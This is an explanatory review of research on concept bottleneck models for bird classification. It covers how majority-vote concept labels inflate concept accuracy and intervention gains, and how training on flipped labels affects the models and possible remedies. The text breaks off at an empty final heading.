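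Accurate species predictions don't show that a model predicts the concepts accurately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tested bottleneck models that get their concept labels from models that match images with text. On CUB, all but one had a species F1 of at least 60%, compared with 69% for an ordinary bottleneck model. But most had a poor concept AUC, and the best reached 79%. On CelebA, their concept AUC never exceeded chance (50%), while the F1 for the final label was always above 95%.

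### The same models with two kinds of label

The models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on each kind of label also differ in AUC and task accuracy. Each row of the table shows a model tested on the kind of label it was trained on. The "local model" computes each concept score from a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. It has no species predictor, so the researchers measured its task accuracy by fitting a linear classifier to its concept scores afterwards.

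| Model | Labels | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Class-level | 94.8% | 89.4% | 72.6% |
| Concept bottleneck model | Per-image | 80.2% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 94.9% | 90.2% | 76.9% |
| Concept embedding model | Per-image | 79.8% | 66.6% | 67.5% |
| Local model | Class-level | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
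| Local model | Per-image | 74.8% | 70.2% | 25.2% |

Class-level labels raise every model's concept accuracy by about 15 points. They raise the AUC of the two standard models even more, by about 24 to 25 points, so the rarity of "present" labels can't explain the difference.

On the per-image labels, the local model has the lowest accuracy but the highest AUC. Workers marked more concepts as present than remained after the vote, so about a quarter of the per-image labels are "present", and a model that always predicted "absent" would score about 75%. The local model's 74.8% is no better than that, and the other two models score only about five points higher. The models' AUCs are not directly comparable, however, because the local model used photographs cropped around the bird and gave less weight to uncertain answers in training.

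The cross-label scores in the bird section show what the models do when the species list and the worker disagree, which happens on about 18% of pairs. Where the two agree, a prediction is right or wrong on both, so these pairs cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. If a model follows the list on a share $s$ of the disputed pairs, then

$$\text{score on class-level labels} - \text{score on per-image labels} = 0.18\,(2s - 1).$$

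The bottleneck model trained on class-level labels scored 94.6% on those labels and 81.1% on the per-image answers, which gives $s$ of about 88%.

| Model | Share of disputed pairs on which it follows the species list, after class-level training | After per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 88% | 61% |
| Concept embedding model | 88% | 62% |
| Local model | 79% | 58% |

The right-hand column needs no special explanation, because the list has "absent" in 64 to 65% of disputed pairs and a model that always answered "absent" would agree with it that often. The standard models with class-level training agree with the list much more often. Even if they matched the list on every disputed "absent", they must also have answered "present" on nearly two thirds of the pairs where the list marks a concept as present and the worker did not.

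### Why 95% is hard to reach by looking

Because the two kinds of label agree on only about 82% of pairs, Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above this level only if it predicts what is typical of the species, including concepts that the photograph doesn't show. For example, if a crow's legs are hidden behind a branch, the model has to infer the label for "black legs" from the rest of the bird.

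Hidden parts are common enough to cause trouble for studies with human participants. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used predicted concepts to help them tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The researchers kept only test photographs in which every relevant body region was clearly visible, so that participants could check the predictions. This excluded birds facing away from the camera, for example. Ordinary concept accuracy on CUB includes photographs with hidden parts.

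The 82% argument is weak because it assumes that the worker described the photograph correctly. The vote may correct some of the workers' mistakes. If a worker overlooks a visible eyebrow stripe and the species list includes it, a model that detects the stripe is rightly scored as correct. How much this helps depends on how many of the disputes are the worker's fault. A model could reach 95% by accurate observation alone only if the worker were wrong, and the list right, in about 13 of every 18 disputed pairs. The 97% of Koh and colleagues would require 15 of 18.

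Without a second set of answers, nobody can rule out that the worker is wrong whenever a worker's label and the class label disagree. This seems unlikely, because some disagreements come from hidden parts and differences between males and females, and in those the worker is right. But the workers' labels are quite noisy. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* left out all the back and tail attributes because their labels were too unreliable, which cut its list from 278 attributes to 204.

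*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also defends voting because it improves overall performance. But scores would rise whether voting removed workers' mistakes or made the labels predictable from the species, so the improvement doesn't settle whether voting is justified. Inferring a hidden leg colour from the species is as reasonable as inferring that a tiger is solitary, but it misleads a user who takes the "black legs" score to describe the legs in the picture.

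### Body concepts that models read from the head

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much concept scores rely on the whole bird by limiting how much of the photograph each score could draw on. With class-level labels, a standard network that sees the whole photograph reached 95.8% concept accuracy. With patches of 33, 17 and 9 pixels, accuracy fell to 90.4%, 84.0% and 76.2%. Part of this drop is unrelated to the species, since a 9-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing. But the model with 33-pixel patches still scored well above 82%, although it can't combine the head, wings and tail into an overall impression of the bird.

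Saralajew and colleagues checked where in the image the local model's concept scores came from. The model never received CUB's body-part positions in training. For each concept tested, they found the patch with the highest score and counted a hit if its centre lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in a photograph 224 pixels wide. They left out concepts such as size and overall shape, which belong to no single part.

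| Part that the concept describes | Hits with class-level training | Hits with per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

After class-level training, the patches with the highest scores for body, wing and tail concepts were mostly on the head. The head is the most useful part for telling many species apart, and with class-level labels anything that identifies the species also predicts its belly colour, so training doesn't favour the belly over the head. Per-image belly labels can differ between two photographs of the same species, so the head predicts them less reliably and more of the highest-scoring patches are on the body.

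After class-level training, most of the model's peaks fall on the head whatever the concept, so the high hit rate for head concepts doesn't show that the model is better at examining heads. A stricter test is whether, for two concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a black wing and a black nape, the peak for each lies closer to its own part than to the other. The score was 0.519 after class-level training and 0.569 after per-image training, where chance is 0.5. Per-image labels help, but most of the problem remains, and the peaks for tail and leg concepts are still almost all in the wrong place.

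The test covers only cases in which the worker was fairly sure of the concept, the model predicted it and the part was visible, so it does not measure false alarms. It also covers only the local model. Standard bottleneck and embedding models combine information from the whole photograph before they compute a score, so their scores have no comparable location. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) first used CUB's part positions for this purpose, and according to Saralajew and colleagues it found that most concepts of standard models failed across eight networks.

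Saralajew and colleagues tested the concept embedding model by blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes and measuring how far the concept's score fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.034, only 0.017 more than after blurring a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using those parts to predict the species even though its concept scores hardly changed. In the local model, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts describing them by 0.135.

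These results come from a single preprint about one dataset, and its standard models use a different network and differently cropped photographs than its local model. The conclusion that concept scores barely depend on the relevant body part has some independent support. In earlier experiments by Naveen Raman and colleagues, masking a region of a CUB photograph changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the region was relevant. The finding that the head stands in for the body has not been independently replicated, and repeating it on another dataset would require one that, like CUB, records where the parts are.

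## How class-level labels raise the gains from correcting concepts

In the standard CUB experiment, a simulated expert corrects the model's concepts using the same species-level labels the model was trained on. A correction about the wing therefore describes how that species' wings usually look, and a few such corrections can identify the species. Accuracy then rises even when nobody could have made those corrections by looking at the photograph.

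### The procedure

For each test photograph, Koh and colleagues repeat four steps.

1. Pick at random one of the 28 concept groups that is still uncorrected, such as wing colour.
2. Look up the class-level labels of the photograph's true species for every concept in that group.
3. Write those labels over the model's estimates, as zeros and ones in the independent model and as the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores in the sequential and joint models.
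4. Recompute the predicted species.

Koh and colleagues ranked the concepts beforehand for the knee data, but they could not do so for the birds because their final bird models also train on the validation photographs. They corrected groups of bird concepts in random order instead. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. Many of the randomly chosen concepts were probably irrelevant to the bird in the photograph.

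Correcting concepts in a better order makes the gains much larger. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sungbin Shin and colleagues corrected one concept at a time and counted the corrections needed to halve the species error. Random order took 43, while starting with the concepts whose predicted probability was closest to 50% took only 12. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, random order took 11 of the 28 groups and starting with the most uncertain groups took 7.

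The way a correction enters the model also affects how much it helps. Corrections helped the independent model most, and Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was partly to blame for the smaller gains in the other two. They trained another joint model whose label predictor receives probabilities, so a correction can set a value directly to 0 or 1. Before any correction, this model misidentified the species in 22.4% of photographs, compared with 19.9% for the first joint model, but corrections improved it more.

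### What an answer gives away

Let $v_{sj}$ be the class-level label of species $s$ for concept $j$, and let $s^*$ be the true species. After the expert has answered for a set $S$ of concepts, the species that still fit all the answers are

$$R_S = \{\, s : v_{sj} = v_{s^*j} \text{ for every } j \in S \,\}.$$

The true species always matches the answers, because they come from its own list, so each further answer can only remove other species. Based on the concept frequencies in *DiConStruct*, the answer "bill shorter than the head" would leave about 112 of the 200 species, and "black nape" would then leave about 29 if bill length and nape colour were unrelated. The label predictor has learned from the same 200 lists, and its scores shift in the same direction, although it doesn't eliminate species explicitly.

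A fully corrected bottleneck on CUB identifies the species, because each of the 200 species appears to have a unique list of 112 binary concept labels. If two species shared a list, a classifier could get only one of them right and would lose about half a percentage point of accuracy. Shin and colleagues report that correcting every concept reduces the species error on CUB to 0%, and Marcou and colleagues' classifier scored 100% when given the true concepts. Saralajew and colleagues also describe the lists as unique to each species.

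A toy case with four species and three concepts shows the difference between an answer about the species and an answer about the bird.

| Species | Black wing | White belly | Hooked bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the label predictor picks the species whose list matches the most estimates. In species B, males have black wings and females have brown ones. Most of the photographs show males, so majority vote labeled the whole species as black-winged. The test photograph shows a female. The model correctly sees a brown wing and a white belly but mistakes her straight bill for a hooked one. Its estimates are 0, 1, 1, and it predicts species D. The expert corrects the bill, then the belly, then the wing.

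| Concept corrected | Estimates, class-level answers | Prediction | Estimates, answers about this bird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1 | D | 0, 1, 1 | D |
| Hooked bill | 0, 1, 0 | C | 0, 1, 0 | C |
| White belly | 0, 1, 0 | C | 0, 1, 0 | C |
| Black wing | 1, 1, 0 | B | 0, 1, 0 | C |

The class-level expert replaces a correct estimate of the wing with a wrong one, which leads the model to the right species, so the intervention counts as a success. When the expert describes the actual bird instead, the model has three correct concepts but predicts the wrong species. For a photograph of a male, the two experts would give the same answers, and the model would predict B with either one.

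Few CUB photographs match their species' list as closely as that male does. The average photograph differs from the list on about 20 of the 112 concepts. These mismatches are spread over 28 groups, so correcting even a few groups will usually involve at least one.

### When the part is out of view

Koh and colleagues saw that an expert can't report the colour of a wing that the photograph doesn't show, but their paper describes two different ways of handling this. According to the main text, they replace a concept only if it is visible, and otherwise keep the model's own estimate. According to an appendix, they set the corrected value of an invisible concept to 0, whatever its value in the species' list.

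The two rules can lead to different species. Suppose a branch hides the wings of a male of species B, and the model has inferred from the rest of the bird that the wings are black. Its estimates are 1, 1, 0 and it answers B. Under the rule in the main text, the wing estimate stays at 1 and the answer stays B. Under the rule in the appendix, the correction changes the wing estimate to 0, so the estimates match the list for species C and the model wrongly answers C.

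Shin and colleagues describe a common practice of setting a concept to zero during correction when the photograph doesn't show it, which they call "nullifying void concepts". They tested it on only the CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error grew with each correction and ended at more than seven times its starting value. The starting value was presumably small, since every concept was right, so the factor of seven doesn't show how much the rule raises the error over the whole test set. Shin and colleagues advise against correcting concepts that the photograph doesn't show.

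The per-image file also has zeros for hidden parts, so the appendix rule takes answers for visible parts from the species' list and answers for hidden parts from the worker's record. This mixture reduces the artifact's effect, so curves drawn with it probably understate the gains from class-level answers alone. Curves from papers that follow different rules are not comparable. For example, a final error of 0% would hardly be possible with zeros for every hidden part.

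### Species accuracy from the workers' answers alone

Saralajew and colleagues measured how well the workers' answers predict the species. Their classifiers received only the 112 answers for each photograph, coded as +1 for present and −1 for absent, and had to name one of the 200 species. The researchers left out the class-level lists because a classifier could simply look up which species each list belongs to.

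The team tried three kinds of classifier in case one was too simple for the task: logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each species; a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units; and XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each reducing the errors of the earlier ones. They chose the settings on the validation photographs and measured accuracy on the test photographs. The network did best, with 37.5%. With little or no filtering of the answers, XGBoost reached about 36% and logistic regression about 32%. Guessing would give 0.5%.

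They also replaced answers below a certainty threshold with a neutral 0. Replacing only the "not visible" answers did not raise accuracy above 37.5%, and keeping only the "definitely" answers cut it to about 25%. Workers' uncertain answers evidently carry information about the species too.

An honest concept model can exceed this concept-only reference accuracy, because some of the workers' labels are wrong and yes-or-no answers leave out details that an image model may detect, such as the particular brown that separates two sparrows. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as the centre of a "reference band".

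The set-up has two further limits. The classifiers had 112 noisy inputs and about 4,800 training photographs, or 24 per species, so more examples would probably help. They also used only the 112 filtered concepts, and might identify more birds if given the workers' answers for all 312 attributes.

The low score also suggests that the contradictions are not independent of one another. Suppose two species' lists differ on 17 concepts, and each of a worker's answers departs from the list at random 18% of the time. The answers would fit the wrong species better only if at least nine of those 17 departed, which would happen about once in 850 photographs. For two species that differ on just five concepts, it would happen about once in 23. Random departures at this rate would leave most species recognisable, at least to a classifier that knew the lists. The real departures probably come in clumps.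 A worker who calls a bird's back buff instead of brown is likely to do the same for its wings and nape, and a female differs from the male on several concepts at once.

### From the reference accuracy to interventions

Saralajew and colleagues did not run interventions, so any link between their 37.5% and intervention gains is an inference. After full correction, an independently trained label predictor $f$ receives the same kind of labels at test time as in training. If those labels are the workers' answers, $f$ does the same task as the concept-only classifiers. Its accuracy would then be about 32% if it is linear, as in the bird model of Koh and colleagues, or up to about 37% if it is a network.

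The joint bottleneck model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on per-image labels identifies the species correctly in 58.2% of photographs without any corrections. If full correction brought a model like this down to the level of the concept-only classifiers, it would lose about 20 points of accuracy, because the scores that $f$ received from the photograph contained more information about the species than the workers' answers do, and the corrections would remove that extra information.

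They also found that the local model often predicts body concepts from the head, which points to the same conclusion. If a standard model's scores work similarly, a label predictor trained on them learns to treat the belly score as evidence about the whole species. When a person looks at the belly and corrects that score, the new number describes only the belly. Saralajew and colleagues present this as a threat to interventions, but they tested only the precondition that the scores respond to the right part of the bird.

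### Interventions without the vote

Shin and colleagues tested this directly by training models on CUB without majority voting. They gave the label predictor a hidden layer of 200 units so that it could learn a more complicated relation between concepts and species. They also retuned the training settings and averaged the results of five runs. Correcting concepts increased the species error, both in random order and when starting with the least certain concepts.

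They also tried an idealised order, in which the expert always corrects the concept with the largest error. No real user could do this, because it requires knowing the answers in advance. With this order the error did fall, though by less than with voted labels, and it began to rise again after about ten concepts. So the large advantage of asking about uncertain concepts first, 12 corrections against 43, comes from the voted labels. Methods for choosing the next question are usually compared on such labels, which may favour methods that are good at finding the answers that best separate 200 fixed lists.

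A forum post, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, reports the same reversal. Its experiments keep 109 CUB concepts but drop the vote, and compare test accuracy before any correction with test accuracy after replacing every concept.

| Training scheme, per-image labels | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | About 70% | About 15% |
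| Sequential | About 40% | About 30% |
| Independent | Near 0 | 40 to 50% |

The joint model starts highest and falls furthest. According to the post, it stores extra information about the species in its concept scores, mostly for concepts that are nearly always absent, whose scores can therefore carry other information. Correction erases that information. The independent model is useless before correction because $f$ has overfitted to the training labels but receives the image model's estimates. It does best after correction because $f$ then gets the kind of input it trained on.

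These numbers are rough. The post describes work in progress and gives the independent model's final accuracy as about 40% in the text but 50% in a footnote. Its experiment also replaced the concepts with values averaged over the training labels to make them more accurate. If those averages were taken per species, they would be soft class-level labels, which might explain why 50% is higher than anything the concept-only classifiers reached. Still, in both the post and Shin's experiment, corrections stop helping sequential and joint models without the class-level vote.

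### Noise or real variation

The vote removes both the workers' mistakes and the real differences between birds of the same species. If only the mistakes mattered, better annotators would restore the gains. An experiment with artificial data separates the two effects.

Shin and colleagues generated a synthetic dataset with 100 classes, 100 examples per class and 100 concepts. About 80% of the concept values are absent, as in CUB. In the basic version, all examples of a class share the same concept values, and each class differs from its closest neighbour on only two concepts. The input is a random linear transformation of these values with noise added. In another version, they flipped each concept value of each example with some probability before generating the input. The concept labels in this version are still correct, because the labels and the input come from the same flipped values.

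More flipping raised the error before and after correction, and made corrections less effective. Even accurate answers about the individual example therefore don't make interventions effective when members of a class vary a lot and neighbouring classes are close together. At a flipping rate of 30%, correcting the least certain concepts first also no longer outperformed other rules. Real birds vary less evenly than this, but the result suggests that a perfect annotator would achieve only part of the gain that majority-vote labels give on CUB.

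Missing concepts limit the gains in a similar way. When the same team hid half the concepts from the model, correcting all the others left an error of about 13%, compared with zero when no concepts were hidden.

They also used SkinCon, 3,230 photographs of skin conditions in which experts labelled each photograph's concepts. The model uses 22 concepts to predict whether the condition is benign or malignant. Correcting all 22 left an average error of around 29%, where chance is 50%. In the sequential and joint models, corrections increased the error.

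Correcting concepts can still help when the labels are per-image. It did on the knee x-rays, where the concepts are the features radiologists use to assign the grade. No comparable rule connects the 22 skin concepts with malignancy, or a worker's description of one photographed bird with its species.

### A control that class-level answers would pass

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether interventions depend on what the concepts mean. For each photograph, the experimenters raised the scores of all the concepts that its labels mark as present and left the other scores unchanged. On CUB, this raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%. It corrected about 61% of the wrong predictions and made about 10% of the right ones wrong, so 388 more photographs were classified correctly overall.

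For comparison, they scrambled the link between the labels and the model's concepts but kept the number of present concepts per photograph and the overall frequency of each concept the same. Accuracy fell to 53.54%. The gain therefore depends on raising the right concepts, not just any concepts by the same amount.

The control with scrambled labels doesn't distinguish labels that describe the bird from labels that only identify its species. A class-level list would raise accuracy when matched to the right concepts and lower it when scrambled, even if half the listed parts were out of view. Testing for the artifact would require correcting the same model's concepts with the species' list and, separately, with labels for the particular photograph, then reporting both accuracy curves.

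### Birds that differ from their species

The vote affects some birds more than others. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most CUB photographs and white ones in a minority. After voting, the model identifies a white-bellied tern correctly when it predicts black underparts, but it can misidentify the bird when it predicts white, even though the photograph shows white. Corrections reduce the error for these birds only when the expert changes the colour to black.

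A user who accurately reports the white belly may therefore be worse off than one who says nothing. Average accuracy hides this because typical birds outnumber the others and gain from every answer. Separate intervention curves for photographs that match their species' list and those that don't would show the difference.

Shin and colleagues extend the argument to people by imagining a model that predicts occupation from a portrait and includes race among its concepts. If most of the physicians in the data are white and the experimenters apply the vote, the model would classify an Asian physician correctly only by predicting that the physician is white. They concede that the example may be somewhat exaggerated. No commonly used concept dataset combines a vote with a concept like race, but the vote would have the same effect on any class with a minority.

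### Could an expert give these answers?

Koh and colleagues call their CUB intervention results "still optimistic" because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and birds of the same species don't always share the same concepts. This leaves open how much the simulated expert differs from a realistic user.

An ornithologist would often give the class-level answer. Shown a crow whose legs are behind a branch, she would say that they are black because she knows crows. But she could also tell the model that the bird is a crow, and then there would be no need to correct its concepts. Koh and colleagues recommend interventions when people find concepts easier to identify than the final label, for example a bird's wing colour rather than its exact species. A person who doesn't know the species can't use it to infer the colour of hidden legs.

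A birdwatcher who took the photograph may have seen the bird's legs before it flew behind the branch, and could truthfully report their colour even though the photograph doesn't show them. Such answers would match the species' list more often than the crowdworkers' answers do, but they would still differ from it for a brown female in a species whose voted wing colour is black.

The workers' answers probably understate how well a real user would do, just as the species' lists overstate it. A careful observer with a field guide would do better than the untrained workers. Full correction gives close to 100% accuracy with the lists and at most about 37% for a classifier that has only the workers' answers. A careful observer would presumably fall somewhere in between, and finding out where would take an experiment in which people look at the photographs and answer.

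### Answers with doubt in them

Real users are also unsure of some answers, while the simulated expert is always certain. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) studies this with CUB-S, a set of soft labels for CUB. People rate how likely a concept is from 0 to 100, a much finer scale than the four certainty scores in the original file.

People's answers cluster at 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, and the paper suggests that people round. Annotators also differ in how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so a 70 from one person may deserve more weight than a 70 from another. The soft labels also raise doubts about the filtering that reduces CUB to 112 concepts.

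A concept embedding model can use a soft answer such as 70 by setting the probability $\hat{p}_i$ to 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. But the percentile rule for raw scores covers only "absent" and "present", so an experimenter would have to invent a value in between.

In the paper's experiments, uncertainty in the answers at test time strongly affected how much random corrections helped. In one comparison, which corrected 8 of 13 concepts, uncertainty during training had a much smaller effect, and training with uncertain labels did little to prepare a model for uncertain answers. A likely explanation is that an uncertain answer carries less information than a firm one. If the only problem were that the label predictor had never been trained on values like 0.7, training with uncertain labels should have helped more.

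That loss adds to the one from hidden parts and unusual plumage. A user who answers 50 for the colour of a hidden wing is accurate, but the class-level expert would give the species' wing colour with complete confidence.

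## What wrong concept labels do to training

A wrong concept label in the training data can affect every later prediction, because the concept predictor $g$ learns from it, whereas a mistaken answer at test time affects only one photograph. Researchers usually study this by flipping a set share of a dataset's concept labels, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

### Flipping labels that the vote had already fixed

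Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flip each yes-or-no concept label in CUB and AwA2 with probability $\gamma$, the noise rate, independently of the others. They then train the model of Koh and colleagues, with a linear label predictor $f$, and average three runs. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, run a similar experiment on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA.

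Both groups start from the 112 processed CUB concepts, so the labels they flip are already the same for every photograph of a class. Flipping 10% of the labels removes "black wing" from about three of the 30 training photographs of crows, whether or not the wings are in view. A second majority vote within each class would correct nearly all of these errors. Even if 30% of the labels were flipped, a vote over 30 photographs would leave only about 1% of them wrong.

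Errors in the real processed labels can't be repaired in this way, because a wrong entry in a species' list appears on every photograph of that species. The flips simulate an annotator who knows the list but makes random mistakes.

Random label flips also add many more false "present" labels than they remove true ones. If a fifth of the labels are "present", flipping 10% of all labels makes 31% of the "present" labels false, and flipping 30% makes 63% of them false. The "present" labels are the most informative about a species, so a flip rate that seems moderate can do serious damage.

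### How much accuracy the flips cost

Park and colleagues found that, with independent training, 10% noise on CUB lowered task accuracy from 74.3% to 57.7%, and 30% noise lowered it to 23.3%. On AwA2, 30% noise lowered it from 86.5% to 77.1%. They report these drops as 16.6%, 51% and 9.4%, which are percentage points; the relative losses are 22%, 69% and 11%. AwA2 has several hundred photographs per animal, and random flips average out better over that many examples than over the 30 or so per species in CUB.

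The size of the drop depends heavily on the training scheme.

| Dataset and scheme | Task accuracy at 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, independent | 57.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% | 4.0% |
| CUB, sequential | 66.6% | 59.3% | 47.0% | 6.1% |
| CUB, joint | 75.2% | 69.2% | 59.8% | 50.1% |
| AwA2, independent | 85.5% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 41.9% |
| AwA2, sequential | 87.6% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 70.1% |
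| AwA2, joint | 84.2% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 81.7% |

The independent and sequential models share the same $g$, which has a concept accuracy of 89.1% on CUB at 30% noise, but the sequential model classifies twice as many birds correctly. Much of the independent model's 51-point loss must therefore come from a mismatch between $g$ and $f$. When trained on labels with 30% flips, $g$ tends to output about 0.3 for an absent concept and 0.7 for a present one. The sequential $f$ was trained on these compressed estimates, whereas the independent $f$ was trained on zeros and ones.

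The joint model loses the least task accuracy and the most concept accuracy. Its concept accuracy on CUB is 85.9%, 78.4%, 67.6% and 57.3% at the four noise rates, always a little below 100% minus the rate. Either memorising the flipped training labels or being scored against flipped test labels would produce this pattern. If the test labels were not flipped, a model with 57.3% concept accuracy, far below the roughly 80% for always answering "absent", still identifies the species in half of the photographs. Its concept scores must then carry information about the species that has little to do with the concepts' names.

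Park and colleagues also changed the species labels at random. Concept noise alone did almost as much damage as concept and species noise together. They suggest that a linear $f$ has too little capacity to memorise wrong species labels. Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar pattern on an artificial task where a model judges whether a board of digits follows a set of rules. With 30% of the final labels flipped, their concept bottleneck model lost about five points and an ordinary network lost about twenty.

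### Which concepts suffer

The flips are spread evenly, but they reduce accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average over all 112 concepts. For Le Conte's sparrow, about 23% of the concepts are susceptible. At 20% noise, accuracy is 66.5% on the susceptible concepts and 99.0% on the rest. At 40% noise, it is 39.6% and 98.6%. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in $f$ are all susceptible.

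They attribute the weakness to the more ambiguous meanings of these concepts. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that the susceptible concepts are mostly the ones the species has. Their share, 23%, is close to the share of "present" labels on CUB. Accuracy below 50% on a yes-or-no question also means the model leans towards the wrong answer. As noise rises, a model that separates the species poorly will predict values closer to each concept's average, which is below one half for most concepts, so it will answer "absent". This barely changes its accuracy on absent concepts but makes it wrong on most present ones. It would also explain why similar concepts are susceptible in repeated runs with different random flips.

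The concept names in the paper don't show which of the two explanations is correct. They include "blue upperparts" and "orange upper tail", which are not among the standard 112 concepts, so the names may come from the unfiltered list of 312.

### Remedies in training and at test time

The first remedy of Park and colleagues is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights $w$ whose training loss $\ell$ stays low even if someone nudges them slightly:

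$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho} \; \ell(w + \varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the nudge and $\rho$ its largest allowed size. On CUB, SAM raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% without noise, from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It gained about 4 to 5 points both without noise and at 10% to 30% noise, so it looks more like a general improvement to training than a remedy for noise. At 30% noise, symmetric cross-entropy, another method designed for noisy labels, did about as well (27.0% compared with 26.6%).

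The second remedy is to correct the concepts with the least certain predictions first. At 20% noise, ten random corrections raised accuracy on CUB from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten least certain concepts raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% with SAM. These corrections again come from the species' list, which makes the gains larger.

Correcting every concept gave 99.8% accuracy after training on unflipped labels, and 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1% after training with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% noise. With up to 30% noise, $f$ still learns each species' list of concepts fairly well because it trains on about 30 noisy copies of each list.

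*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports a noise test that corrupts up to half of the predicted concepts at test time, without changing training. A classifier that compared the whole list of predicted concepts with each class's expected list lost less accuracy than one that added up weighted concept scores. The test measures how well $f$ tolerates wrong concept predictions, not what $g$ learns from wrong labels.

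*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives a method for estimating what retraining on corrected labels would produce, first for $g$ and then for $f$, whose inputs change when $g$ does. The method can't find the wrong labels, so someone has to identify them first.

### A loss based on preferences

Penaloza and colleagues change the loss function instead. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy, which treats the dataset's label as the truth. Their Concept Preference Optimization (CPO) assumes only that the dataset's label $c$ is better than a label $c'$ drawn at random from the model's own prediction. They adapted it from a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. The loss is

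$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_0(c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(c' \mid x)}{\pi_0(c' \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $c$ for photograph $x$, $\pi_0$ is a prior guess, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In most experiments the prior gives both labels the same probability, so it cancels out.

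For a single concept, if the drawn label equals the dataset's label, the loss is the constant $\log 2$ and the model doesn't change. If they differ, the loss is $-\log \pi(c \mid x)$, which is ordinary cross-entropy. They differ with probability $1 - \pi(c \mid x)$, so the average update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by that probability.

Suppose the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.9.

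| Label in the dataset | Size of the cross-entropy update | Average size of the CPO update |
|---|---|---|
| Present (correct) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Absent (flipped) | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels move the CPO update less far from its noise-free value than they move the cross-entropy update. But CPO updates are always smaller, and halving the cross-entropy loss would also keep its updates closer to their noise-free values. Under CPO, a flipped label produces an update 81 times as large as a correct label does, compared with only 9 times under cross-entropy. The proof therefore doesn't explain why CPO would resist noise.

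The formula implies that CPO makes models less confident. If 70% of similar photographs have the label "present", cross-entropy settles at a prediction of 0.70, while CPO settles at about 0.60. Lower confidence could be useful when part of a bird is hidden. In one example, when the experimenters covered a bird that had white underparts, the cross-entropy model gave "white underparts" a probability of 0.01 and the CPO model gave it 0.53. Over many photographs, however, models trained with the two losses differed only modestly in how they responded to covered areas.

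Besides uniform flips, they tried two more realistic kinds of noise on CUB. One flips labels at a rate that depends on the workers' certainty scores, rising in steps from 10% for labels rated "definitely" to 40% for those rated "not visible". The other changes labels within a concept group, as when an annotator calls a red wing brown. The table gives task accuracy for jointly trained models.

| Model and loss | No added noise | Noise scaled to certainty | Group noise, 20% | Group noise, 40% |
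|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, cross-entropy | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept bottleneck, CPO | 80.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| Concept embedding, cross-entropy | 80.0% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Concept embedding, CPO | 80.7% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 73.6% |

For the plain bottleneck, CPO leads by 4.7 points without added noise and by 6.0 with certainty-scaled noise, so most of its advantage comes from something other than resistance to the added flips. Part of it could come from resistance to errors already in the labels, or to random cropping during training, which can cut a labeled feature out of the picture.

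CPO preserves species predictions much better than concept predictions. At 40% group noise, the CPO bottleneck classifies 78.0% of the birds correctly, but its concept AUC falls from 95.2% to 69.5%. With cross-entropy, the AUC falls from 93.7% to 65.2%. According to one sentence in the paper's appendix, CPO is the less robust loss under group noise, but the figures next to that sentence show the opposite on CUB.

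### How the flips differ from real disagreement

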